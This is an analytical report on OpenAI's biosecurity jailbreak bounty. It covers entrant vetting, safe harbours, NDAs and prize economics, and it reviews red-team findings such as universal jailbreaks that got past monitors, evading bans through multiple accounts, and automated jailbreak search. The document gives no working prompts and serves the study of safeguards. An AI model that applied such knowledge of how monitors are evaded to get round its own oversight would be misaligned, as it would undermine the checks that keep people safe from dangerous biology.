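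The bounty also doesn't cover people who piece together harmless answers without a jailbreak. OpenAI rates this risk as low and cites a test with novices. Contractors with scientific backgrounds outside biology took two 60-minute quizzes on producing the toxin abrin or anthrax. They had search engines and other resources for one quiz, and ChatGPT agent for the other. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, and on anthrax it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with.

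These results are good evidence against a very large effect, which OpenAI designed the study to detect, but they do not rule out a moderate one. If the groups are treated as independent, the abrin figures are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15. More importantly, an hour-long quiz is a poor test of the danger in question, which is someone assembling pieces over many sessions. OpenAI used the same argument for GPT-5, a different model, without describing a new novice test in its account of the safeguards.

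The bounty also doesn't test whether OpenAI can tell that several accounts belong to one person, because OpenAI already knows who the entrants are. OpenAI's own analysis of weak points includes attackers who spread their activity over multiple accounts, take over other people's accounts or come back after a ban. The enforcement staff handle these problems, and nobody can win the prize by exposing them.

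### Whether attackers can keep a jailbreak going

The most direct criticism of OpenAI's reasoning appeared the week after ChatGPT agent launched. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post from AI Lab Watch, which scrutinises AI companies' safety claims, said the "shakiest" assumption in OpenAI's case was that users won't be able to jailbreak the system persistently. Its author also expected bans to be ineffective, because people could use multiple accounts. Since testers had found vulnerabilities, which OpenAI then fixed, the author thought it was unclear how hard it would be to find more.

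The post rated OpenAI's work overall as similar in quality to that of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and better than everyone else's. It also described misuse through a company's own service as relatively easy to solve compared with dangers such as model theft. But it pointed out that this was the first time OpenAI had called a model safe because of its safeguards, and not just because the model lacked dangerous abilities. OpenAI's safety claim therefore depends on the assumption about persistence being right.

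OpenAI has not answered the post directly, but its system cards partly address it. OpenAI says it has measures to stop a banned person from returning through another account, but does not describe them. It may ask developers who reach GPT-5 through their own software for identity or payment details before allowing access. It also introduced a way for these developers to label their individual users, so that it can block one person without cutting off a whole company. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI could also apply stricter blocking to a suspicious account or restrict its access to biology without banning it.

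All of this makes it harder to start again after a ban, but OpenAI has published very little about how well it works. OpenAI does not report testing whether any of the red teamers it banned in its enforcement trial could get back in, which AI Lab Watch expects attackers to try. If an account lasted for 20 useful answers and a project needed 300, the attacker would need 15 accounts. How serious an obstacle that is depends on how OpenAI links accounts to people, which outsiders can't judge.

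Bans probably work best against people who are still searching for a jailbreak. AI Lab Watch's objection is strongest when someone gets a working jailbreak from a friend or an online forum and never has to search. OpenAI has to rely on remediation in those cases, though it at least has a chance of noticing a jailbreak posted on a forum.

Later evidence from cybersecurity favours the sceptics on how hard new jailbreaks are to find. OpenAI reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expected further testing to reveal similar ones. The institute had information that a real attacker would not, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the monitor's reasoning. The biology safeguards may also be stronger, since OpenAI's monitoring system catches more of the dangerous cases in biology. Still, the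 institute kept finding jailbreaks after OpenAI fixed earlier ones, as one would expect if AI Lab Watch were right that fixing known jailbreaks is little evidence of how hard the next will be to find.

*ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, which Teran wrote for the nonprofit NTI, was friendlier but ended with some of the same doubts. Teran praised OpenAI for taking precautions before it had definite proof of danger. Teran also left open several questions, including how well the system would resist jailbreaking and how quickly and effectively OpenAI could detect and stop a malicious user. Teran believed detection was feasible because weapons projects take a long time, and described OpenAI as looking for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. OpenAI itself describes blocking as its first defense and detection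 as the backup.

The bounty can help test whether the models can be jailbroken, within the limits of its winning condition. It can show little about how quickly OpenAI would detect a jailbreak, because OpenAI already knows who the testers are and what they are trying to do. To measure detection, OpenAI could let some vetted researchers use accounts that its reviewers couldn't recognise, and publish how many forbidden answers each researcher received before anyone intervened.

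## Deciding who may test, what they may publish and what they are paid

Anyone could apply to OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT agent, but only people OpenAI had accepted or invited could compete. OpenAI is therefore accurate when it describes the bounty in the ChatGPT agent system card as both "public" and limited to "selected" researchers.

### An open contest or a vetted list

An open contest would bring in more people, including some with more unusual backgrounds. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, argues that outsiders contribute a wider range of expertise and new approaches, and that they work faster. OpenAI's staff and hired specialists already try the attacks that experienced people think of. A hobbyist with no affiliation might try something none of them would, but OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience,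 so it may well turn the hobbyist away.

Vetting does more to protect the question set than to limit who gets practice at extracting dangerous biology from a model. Limiting practice is the usual argument for vetting, but anyone with a ChatGPT account can already practise. If the questions follow the critical steps of a weapons project, anyone who read them would learn which steps matter. Thousands of contestants would not keep the questions secret, though a few dozen vetted people might, and OpenAI could not sensibly reuse the questions after a leak.

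An open contest could also give real attackers cover, because anyone OpenAI's reviewers caught asking for forbidden material could claim to be competing. A company can reduce this problem by holding the contest on a separate demonstration site, as Anthropic did in 2025, though it then learns less about the product people use. OpenAI could also let anyone compete on harmless stand-in questions and show the real ones only to those who did well.

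Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing back. This evidence comes from the authors' informal conversations with each other and with colleagues. They admit that the sample is skewed, and the evidence predates the bio bounty by more than a year. Still, the bounty's public terms wouldn't prevent the same thing. OpenAI names the kinds of experience it wants, but it doesn't promise applicants a decision by any date or a reason for rejecting them.

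Longpre and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI companies let universities or nonprofits choose which researchers may test their models, with each institution responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan already acts as a go-between for researchers who want Meta's social media data. A biosecurity organisation could vet applicants for the bio bounty. That would make favouritism less likely, unless OpenAI chose only one or two friendly partners.

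Accepted entrants also see much less of the system than some other testers. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its policy text and the monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some of its defences so the institute could test the others separately. Over four rounds of testing and patching, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

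As far as the public terms show, bounty entrants use an ordinary account, so they often can't tell whether the model refused, a filter caught the question or the interface cut off the answer. This makes their position more like a real attacker's, but it also makes a hundred fruitless hours of their testing weaker evidence of robustness than a hundred fruitless hours of the institute's.

### Permission to break the rules

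OpenAI's ordinary rules prohibit jailbreaking even when the purpose is to improve safety. The version of its *Usage policies* that took effect on 20 November 2026 bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Its *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit users from bypassing its "safety mitigations" and allow the company to suspend or close the account of anyone who does.

Accepted entrants presumably have permission to look for jailbreaks, since OpenAI has asked them to. OpenAI's usage policies allow exceptions for specific partners, but each exception covers only the approved use. If the bounty works the same way, someone accepted to test GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop might break the rules by trying the same prompt in ChatGPT. OpenAI does not promise in the public terms that it won't act against entrants' accounts or sue them, though the documents entrants sign may include both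 promises. It can exempt accounts from some enforcement, because it has done so for the UK institute.

The most likely consequence for a researcher who tests without permission is losing their account. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into users who asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons or poisons in the summer of 2025. Most of the questions concerned poisons. OpenAI suspended the users but did not notify the authorities, according to a South Korean account of the same investigation, *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026). A reviewer could mistake an uninvited safety researcher for one of those users. OpenAI offers appeals but doesn't promise to restore the accounts of people who were doing honest research.

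Lawsuits are a more remote danger. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues pointed to two American laws that companies could use against researchers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, though applying it to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers breaking technical locks on copyrighted material. OpenAI's standard American terms send most disputes to private arbitration, but either side can still ask a court to stop unauthorised use of the service, an exception that helps OpenAI more than its users.

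Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises, which they call safe harbours. In the legal one, a company promises not to sue people who research its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In the technical one, it promises not to penalise those people's accounts, and to reinstate any account it penalises by mistake. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. Protection would depend on what the researcher had done, so someone who misused a finding would lose that protection.

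Judging testers only after they have tested a model is harder to defend in biology than in most other areas, because closing a malicious tester's account does not take back a dangerous protocol they have already extracted. An attacker could also report one jailbreak to look respectable and keep a better one. These risks are a good reason to approve biology testers in advance, which the 2024 proposal also allows, but they don't justify leaving approved testers unsure of their legal position.

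OpenAI could easily publish the protections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, recommends safe harbours that protect researchers from both lawsuits and suspensions if they disclose responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Companies can offer these without waiting for legislation, by posting explicit testing permissions on their websites and promising not to retaliate.

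After seeing a draft of the 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though they still found the scope ambiguous. That wording is hard to reconcile with the present ban on unsolicited safety testing, and a cautious researcher would assume that the ban applies.

A safe harbour may also not cover jailbreaks. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws. Of the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws, 67% had some kind of safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of those whose policies did not mention AI. But the policies mentioned jailbreaks only 11 times, and only three vendors accepted them as valid reports.

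OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it launched in March and points researchers to its private campaigns instead. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. Otherwise, an applicant OpenAI rejects for the bio bounty has no obvious way to get paid for a biology jailbreak, and may have broken the rules by finding it.

A company also cannot protect researchers from prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but its definition concerns security flaws and may not cover persuading a model to explain a pathogen. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to confirm publicly that a researcher had acted in good faith if someone else took legal action against the researcher. Such confirmation could matter a great deal to a biology tester whose chat history looks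 like preparation for an attack.

### What the NDA protects and what it hides

There are good reasons to keep a working biology jailbreak secret. Novices could copy a published prompt before OpenAI fixed the problem, and close variants may still work after the fix. The same prompt may also work on other companies' models, whose developers would have had no warning. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues say some people publish jailbreaks irresponsibly on social media, partly because it is hard to find out where to report them.

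These are reasons to protect the prompts, the questions and the model's answers. But in the first three rounds, OpenAI's agreement also covered all "findings" and "communications". Read literally, those terms bar entrants from announcing a win, complaining that OpenAI wrongly rejected a jailbreak, or revealing that a month of work found nothing. The full agreement isn't public and may contain exceptions, but if it doesn't, outsiders know only what OpenAI chooses to disclose.

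OpenAI has reported the results of other tests without revealing the attacks. It disclosed in the ChatGPT agent card that 16 specialists with relevant PhDs had made 179 submissions before launch, and that 16 of these submissions included answers that exceeded its internal risk thresholds. It also reported that FAR.AI had spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial vulnerabilities. Publishing the number of bounty entrants, the hours they worked and the number of questions their best prompts cleared would be about as safe.

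Timing is a more reasonable concern, because news that somebody has won could encourage attackers to look for the same weakness before OpenAI fixes it. Under the safe-harbour proposal, researchers keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing the details would be illegal. Ninety days should be long enough to withhold the fact that a biology jailbreak existed, though it may be far too short for the text of the jailbreak. OpenAI's public terms do not specify when, or whether, the duty of secrecy ends.

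The NDA also makes it harder for developers to learn from one another. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, and OpenAI's channel for security flaws did both. But recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to report it to each one. The forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on the longest.

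If a prompt that jailbreaks GPT-5.5 also works on a competitor's model, the bio bounty's ban on disclosing prompts and findings appears to stop the entrant from warning the competitor without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI could pass on the warning itself, but it has not publicly committed to doing so.

This objection to the NDA seems the strongest, because it could be met without publishing anything. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that the 2026 paper is named after, turns one submission into a standard report that the researcher can send to several developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped develop it. OpenAI could amend the NDA to let entrants share a jailbreak confidentially with other affected developers, perhaps after a short delay. Telling more people would make a leak more likely, but the companies that need to fix the problem would hear about it.

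Secrecy also limits public recognition, which many researchers care about. OpenAI publicly credits people who find technical security flaws in its products, but that policy excludes jailbreaks. An academic who joins the bio bounty may have nothing to publish afterwards, and a freelancer may have nothing to show future clients, so nearly all of their reward has to come from the prize.

### What a first-finder prize is worth

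A tester who has a 10% chance of being first to find a universal jailbreak after 100 hours of work would earn an average of $2,500 from a $25,000 prize, or $25 an hour. A $50,000 prize would raise that to $50 an hour. But nine out of ten such attempts would earn nothing, and a tester who made seven of them, working 700 hours, would have only about a 52% chance of winning at least once.

A tester's chance of being first also depends on how many others are trying. Suppose each tester works for 100 hours and has an independent 10% chance of finding a qualifying jailbreak, and only the first to find one gets paid.

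| Testers | Chance that anyone succeeds | Each tester's chance of being first | Expected hourly pay, $25,000 prize | Expected hourly pay, $50,000 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | $25 | $50 |
| 5 | 41% | 8.2% | $20 | $41 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.5% | $16 | $33 |
| 20 | 88% | 4.4% | $11 | $22 |
| 50 | over 99% | 2.0% | $5 | $10 |

With more entrants, OpenAI is more likely to hear about a jailbreak, but each entrant can expect to earn less. With 20 testers, each can expect to earn less per hour from the doubled prize than a lone tester would from the original. Entrants can't calculate their expected pay accurately, because none of the public terms state the number of places. If OpenAI now pays every winner, as the July 2026 wording may mean, the expected pay stays at $50 an hour no matter how many people enter.

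A red teamer hired at an assumed $100 an hour would earn $10,000 for 100 hours of work, whatever the result. To match that on average, a bounty hunter would need a 40% chance of winning $25,000, or a 20% chance of winning $50,000. Ten hired testers would cost OpenAI $100,000 for 1,000 hours. In the example above, ten people competing for $25,000 would cost it about $16,000 on average.

A bounty costs OpenAI less than hiring testers but gives it less information. OpenAI can ask hired testers to record every approach they tried, examine parts of the system that look unpromising and report when they find nothing. A bounty hunter has little reason to write up failures. The three partial vulnerabilities FAR.AI found were useful to OpenAI before launch, but OpenAI would decide how much, if anything, to pay a bounty entrant for partial vulnerabilities.

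### Races, near misses and graded rewards

Paying only the first finder encourages entrants to submit a jailbreak as soon as it works on every question in the set, before a rival claims the money. OpenAI can then start on a fix sooner. But entrants have less reason to find out how far the jailbreak extends beyond those questions, which OpenAI would also want to know.

An entrant who has nearly succeeded can instead have an incentive to delay reporting. Suppose an entrant has a prompt that answers four of the five GPT-5.5 questions and thinks another 50 hours would give a 30% chance of getting the fifth. With a $25,000 prize, continuing is worth $7,500 on average. Reporting now might bring $2,000, or nothing, and OpenAI might fix the weakness before the entrant could finish. Keeping quiet makes financial sense, even though the prompt already works for anyone else who finds it. The 30% chance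 and the $2,000 are invented, since OpenAI has not published a scale for partial wins. Fear of a rival reporting first might change the entrant's mind, but only if the rival seems close.

A published scale would make early reports more attractive. If four answers reliably earned $8,000, this entrant would do better to report them immediately. OpenAI could also let people report a near miss without giving up their chance at the main prize, by judging their later attempts against the system as it was before the fix. With graded payment, however, entrants might collect easy partial awards and never attempt the full set, and OpenAI would have to judge many more submissions. The $10,000 prize that OpenAI dropped in 2026 was a limited form of grading.

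Graded payment is common in other bounties. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public information on rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same severity levels and payments as for ordinary software flaws, and the other 13 had separate price ranges. According to Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, OpenAI's own security bounty started in 2023 with a top reward of $20,000 and attracted hundreds of people, who found 14 flaws in the first 24 hours. Universal jailbreaks are much harder to find than small software flaws, so the bio bounty could not expect reports at that rate. But graded payments would give its entrants something to aim for short of the full prize.

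A first-finder rule also discourages people from continuing after somebody wins. A second universal jailbreak that works differently from the first would show OpenAI that its fix had not solved the wider problem, but the 2025 rules did not guarantee its finder any payment. The public terms do not specify whether OpenAI tells entrants when the main prize has been won. Many will probably stop if it does, but otherwise they may spend weeks competing for money they can no longer win.

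There is little evidence on whether a bigger prize changes what people find. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that bounties increase the number of reported software flaws, often for less than a company would spend on finding them itself. That supports paying outsiders, but it doesn't show that researchers would find more jailbreaks for $50,000 than for $25,000. The effect of OpenAI's increase in July 2026 is also hard to isolate, because the company added a new model and began accepting applications continuously at the same time, and may also have dropped the first-finder rule.

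A larger prize would probably affect who enters more than how hard each entrant works. At $25 an hour, with a 90% chance of getting nothing, a skilled security consultant has little financial reason to take part. At $50, the offer is still poor for someone with well-paid work, though it might attract a specialist who thinks their chance of winning is well above 10%. But a larger prize can't bring in an unknown hobbyist whose application OpenAI has turned down.

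## What happened after the bounties opened: fixes, published results and other tests

In July 2025 OpenAI promised to fix any universal jailbreaks found through its bounty and outlined how it would do so. It has since published a good deal about other attempts to break the same safeguards, but it does not appear to have published any results from the bounty.

### From a report to a fix

OpenAI sends jailbreaks from the bounty to its rapid remediation team, which also handles jailbreaks from other sources. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI says it looks for jailbreaks on social media and other outside sites, and among the biology questions that people send to the live product.

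The team first checks whether it can reproduce the jailbreak. One failed attempt proves little, because a model's answers vary. A jailbreak that works one time in five will fail five times in a row about 33% of the time. The team would need 14 attempts to bring the risk of wrongly dismissing it below 5%.

It then confirms that OpenAI's systems did not detect the attack. Someone who posts a screenshot of a forbidden answer can't see whether a monitor flagged the conversation. If one did, the safeguards partly worked and reviewers may already be looking at the account. If not, others could be using the same attack unnoticed.

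Next, the team patches the automated systems. It may also update the safety policy and the tests that OpenAI runs on its models. The policy has to change if it allowed a dangerous answer, since a monitor that applied it perfectly would still let that answer through. Adding the jailbreak to the tests protects later models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that none worked again. Finally, the team decides whether the model needs retraining. OpenAI says the work "may include" these steps, so a given jailbreak might not go through all of them.

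A year later, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI summarised the process as reproducing, mitigating and retesting. It had not mentioned retesting in its 2025 description. Trying the same text again only shows whether that text still works, so a better retest is to let the person who found the jailbreak try to get around the fix.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of the company's testing with the UK AI Security Institute, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

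Some of the problems were configuration mistakes that let forbidden material in or out without triggering moderation, which engineers can correct much like ordinary software bugs. Other reports led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. The institute also found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, some by hand and some with automated attacks, and OpenAI used them to improve the monitors and measure the improvement. That kind of fix is harder to trust because similar jailbreaks may still work.

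OpenAI's case for safety depends on fixing problems quickly, but in publicly describing its rapid remediation process, it gives no deadline or typical repair time. The few dates it has published come from testing outside the bounties. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But when it released GPT-5, it was still patching a biology jailbreak that the UK institute had used to get past every layer of safeguards.

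Neither case shows how long OpenAI takes to fix a biology jailbreak that an outsider finds in a released product, the kind of jailbreak the bounty is meant to produce.

### Searching for jailbreaks by machine

OpenAI also searches for universal jailbreaks automatically. For GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, about the computing work a thousand Nvidia A100 chips would do in 29 days. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, the search would have cost about $700,000, as much as fourteen of the bounty's $50,000 prizes.

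OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks with several methods, including reinforcement learning, in which an attacking system learns from the attempts that succeed. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps. This showed whether the jailbreak worked on many tasks and whether it made the model less capable.

With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time in an early round of testing. The rate fell to 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

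The 0% applies only to that one attack. OpenAI says it improved its safeguards' coverage of the universal jailbreaks it found this way, but it reports success rates only for hacking, which is easier to score automatically than biology. Its figures for the next round of improvements also cover hacking and not biology. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

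Automated search may eventually make some of the bounty redundant. It can run day and night, and OpenAI said it would continue the search after GPT-5.6's release. But the UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6, so the automated search had not found everything that skilled people could. The bounty is most useful if entrants try attacks that OpenAI's automated systems don't.

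### No published results from the bounty

OpenAI does not appear to have said how many people applied to any version of the bounty, how many it accepted or how long they spent testing. It also does not appear to have announced a winner, a payment or a fix that came from a bounty report. Entrants can't easily provide this information themselves, because the NDA covers their findings.

OpenAI gives no information in its July 2026 announcement about what earlier entrants found, although a year had passed since the first bounty. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a short entry on the bounty but no results, because OpenAI published the card on the day applications opened.

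This silence is very weak evidence about whether anyone won. OpenAI has good security reasons to hide a win, and it does not seem to be in the habit of reporting on bounties at all. It might be more likely to report a bounty that nobody won, to advertise that its safeguards held. If, to use invented figures, it would stay silent 90% of the time after a win and 70% of the time otherwise, someone who began by thinking a win was as likely as not should put the chance of a win at 56%. The estimate stays close to 50% whenever OpenAI is about equally likely to stay silent in either case.

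OpenAI may have made the bounty permanent because entrants sent in useful jailbreaks, or because it is a cheap way to keep looking for them, so the decision is also weak evidence of what entrants found.

### Tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI published much more about the testers it asked to attack its biological safeguards before release. They included people it recruited itself, FAR.AI, the UK institute and Gray Swan, which runs an online platform where people compete to jailbreak models.

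| Model | Testers | Effort | What they found | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 red teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 179 submissions; no hours given | 16 submissions above the internal risk threshold | Patched them or ruled the content allowed |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities | No specific fix described |
| ChatGPT agent and the earlier model o3 | UK AI Security Institute | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks | Patched all seven |
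| GPT-5 | 19 red teamers with PhDs in biology | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 potential jailbreaks, three with practically useful content | Judged that the monitor would have blocked those three |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan's competitors | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful jailbreak reports | Judged that the monitor would have blocked 58 of 60 it reviewed |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities and a possible full bypass that gave poor answers | Began fixing some; planned more work after release |
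| GPT-5 | UK AI Security Institute | Not given | Several jailbreaks of the model alone, and one past every layer | Was still patching the last one at release |

For ChatGPT agent, each of the 16 specialists chose a rubric listing the information someone would need for part of a weapons project, then tried to get the model to score as highly as possible on it. An expert guided the marking. This method measures how useful an answer would be, which makes it a better test than counting refusals.

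The specialists thought 110 of their 179 submissions were unsafe. They thought the other 69 were safe, and 25 of those were complaints that the model had refused something harmless. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says it either patched each one or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It does not say how many fell into each group, so anywhere from none to all of the 16 could have been real failures. The specialists were attacking early versions of the monitors, and OpenAI does not report asking them to try again after its fixes.

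The three vulnerabilities FAR.AI found each got past some of the layers of safeguards, but not all. FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biology jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly, but it spent only forty hours on the testing, the equivalent of one person's working week.

The UK institute's findings were more worrying because seven universal attacks it had found while testing o3 and an earlier set of safeguards also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Old jailbreaks can therefore still work on a new model, so it makes sense to include them in its tests. OpenAI said it had patched all seven attacks and would give the institute the updated system for further testing.

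GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT agent, so the institute's later jailbreak of every layer presumably beat monitors that OpenAI had only recently improved. By September the institute believed that OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards substantially. With its privileged access, the institute could still find universal attacks, but doing so now took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags.

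OpenAI ran three testing campaigns of its own on GPT-5. In one, people who had PhDs or were studying for them tried to produce harmful conversations with gpt-5-thinking and o3, then judged which model had behaved more safely. They preferred gpt-5-thinking 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%). In another, testers tried to score as high as possible on ten weapons-related rubrics. The two models' scores were similar, though o3 often revealed slightly more. On this evidence, GPT-5's own resistance was only modestly better than o3's.

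Testers in the third campaign looked for jailbreaks in the API, the service through which developers connect their own software to the model. About half of the 19 testers had long experience attacking OpenAI's models this way, and OpenAI chose the rest for their background in computational biology. They shared discoveries in a group chat and built on one another's work. On average they produced a report every 8.2 hours. Most reports contained some forbidden material, but only three, or one for every 127 hours of expert work, had specific information that OpenAI thought would be practically useful for developing a weapon. None of the three had to meet the bounty's requirement that a jailbreak work across a whole question set.

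OpenAI says that its monitor would have blocked those three. It checked this afterwards on saved conversations, which is reassuring about those particular answers but is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who could change the prompt and try again after being blocked. The testers did face a prototype of the monitoring system, so they had some pressure to adapt, but not to the version that OpenAI used for its final judgement.

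The same problem affects the Gray Swan results. Competitors succeeded in 0.98% of their attempts against the ten rubrics. OpenAI sorted the 277 successes into six types of jailbreak and reviewed ten examples of each. It concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two had been wrongly graded as harmful.

People competing in Gray Swan's contest were also blocked once every four messages on average. At that rate, someone who sent 100 messages would be blocked about 25 times, which should give OpenAI's reviewers plenty of warning if they connect the blocks to one person. This supports OpenAI's claim that searching for a jailbreak is risky, but not its claim that a finished one will be easy to detect.

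FAR.AI attacked the layers together, so its results are more relevant to the bounty. In 80 hours it found a possible way around the monitoring system, but using it made the model's answers much worse. It found no jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced good answers. One general technique bypassed some of the layers and could have extracted some information, but using it would in practice have triggered action against the account. OpenAI was acting on some of FAR.AI's findings when it released GPT-5, and planned to strengthen the system afterwards.

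OpenAI says its own testing of the biological safeguards totals more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. Most of that testing is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives both the hours and the findings only for the 19-person API campaign and FAR.AI's two tests, which together took about 500 hours.

### Less detail about newer models

OpenAI reports that experts working at length on biology jailbreaks could make GPT-5.5 itself fail, but that the monitor identified the high-priority jailbreaks they found. It also reports that the safeguards in the released configuration blocked every severe jailbreak that the testers had found and OpenAI had verified. OpenAI did not publish the number of testers, hours or jailbreaks, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this test was harder than the ones in 2025.

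In April 2026, SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 with the biology filters switched off. It thought they were better than OpenAI's previous leading model at withholding practical and dual-use information. But it did not systematically try to jailbreak them, and said it was still uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards.

The GPT-5.5 card also describes a test of safeguards against hacking. The UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI responded by changing its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final ones worked because of a configuration problem in the version it received.

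For GPT-5.6, four private organisations started testing on 3 June 2026, five weeks before release. They could read the monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers labelled each attempt, and several already knew OpenAI's safeguards from earlier launches. OpenAI says it dealt before release with everything they found, but again gives no count of biology jailbreaks.

As part of its preparations for more dangerous models, OpenAI showed some trusted outside organisations its scenarios for new kinds of biological threat. This work led to six new test tasks. In what OpenAI calls an early result, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red teamers used when attempting those tasks.

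*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got major chatbots to give information about biological weapons within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. This is good evidence that jailbreaking remains a problem across the industry. But 88% is the highest rate in the study, not an estimate for OpenAI's products, and eliciting some weapons information is easier than meeting the bounty's conditions.

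The newest independent evidence is SecureBio's December 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which shows that OpenAI restored the model's missing refusals on DNA-synthesis screening within a week of SecureBio's preliminary findings. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and reported those findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied the corrected version, which refused every request, on 6 November, eleven days before the public release.

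This is the clearest public example of OpenAI learning of a weakness in its biological safeguards and fixing it, with dates and measurements from before and after. The fix took a week, but the model was unreleased and OpenAI knew exactly which behaviour to change. SecureBio used a benchmark of direct requests, so the updated model's perfect score doesn't show how well it resists jailbreaks.

### How much a bounty without a winner would prove

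Suppose OpenAI announced that 50 people had tried to win the bounty and all had failed. If the testers worked independently and each had the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 50 would fail is (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%. We could therefore say with 95% confidence that a tester's chance of success was no more than about 6%. Dividing three by the number of testers gives roughly the same limit.

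| Testers, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on each tester's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The 6% limit applies to one person's chance of success. If the true chance were 5.8%, another 50 people with the same ability would have a 95% chance of producing at least one universal jailbreak. So even if 50 testers found none, the next 50 could still be very likely to find one.

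The testers would not be equally capable, either. If only five of the 50 had the skill to find a universal jailbreak, we would learn almost nothing from the other 45 failures, and the upper bound for a skilled tester would be 45%. OpenAI also chooses the entrants, who may differ from the attackers it worries about. Its vetting could produce an unusually strong group or leave out some of the best jailbreakers, and outsiders can't tell which.

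Testers also differ in effort. If 30 of the 50 signed the NDA and then did very little, the bound should be calculated from the other 20, which makes it 14%. Counting hours would be better than counting people. Suppose 50 testers each worked 20 hours, the average in the GPT-5 API campaign, and found nothing in those 1,000 hours. If the chance of finding a jailbreak were the same in every hour, the result would still be consistent with one discovery every 334 hours. A single attacker working full time would work that many hours in a little over eight weeks, well within the weeks or months that OpenAI thinks a weapons project would take. The chance probably isn't constant, since people learn as they go, so a long effort by one person may be more dangerous than the same number of hours spread over 50 people.

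Another weak point is that entrants may not be independent, since they may work in teams or all begin with the same well-known techniques. Ten teams of five are closer to ten independent testers than to 50, and ten testers would give a bound of 26%. In the Gray Swan review, leaving out the two grading errors, OpenAI judged that its monitor would have blocked all 58 real jailbreaks in its sample. Those jailbreaks were variations on six types. Counting each type only once gives an upper bound of 39% on the monitor's miss rate, compared with about 5% if all 58 were independent.

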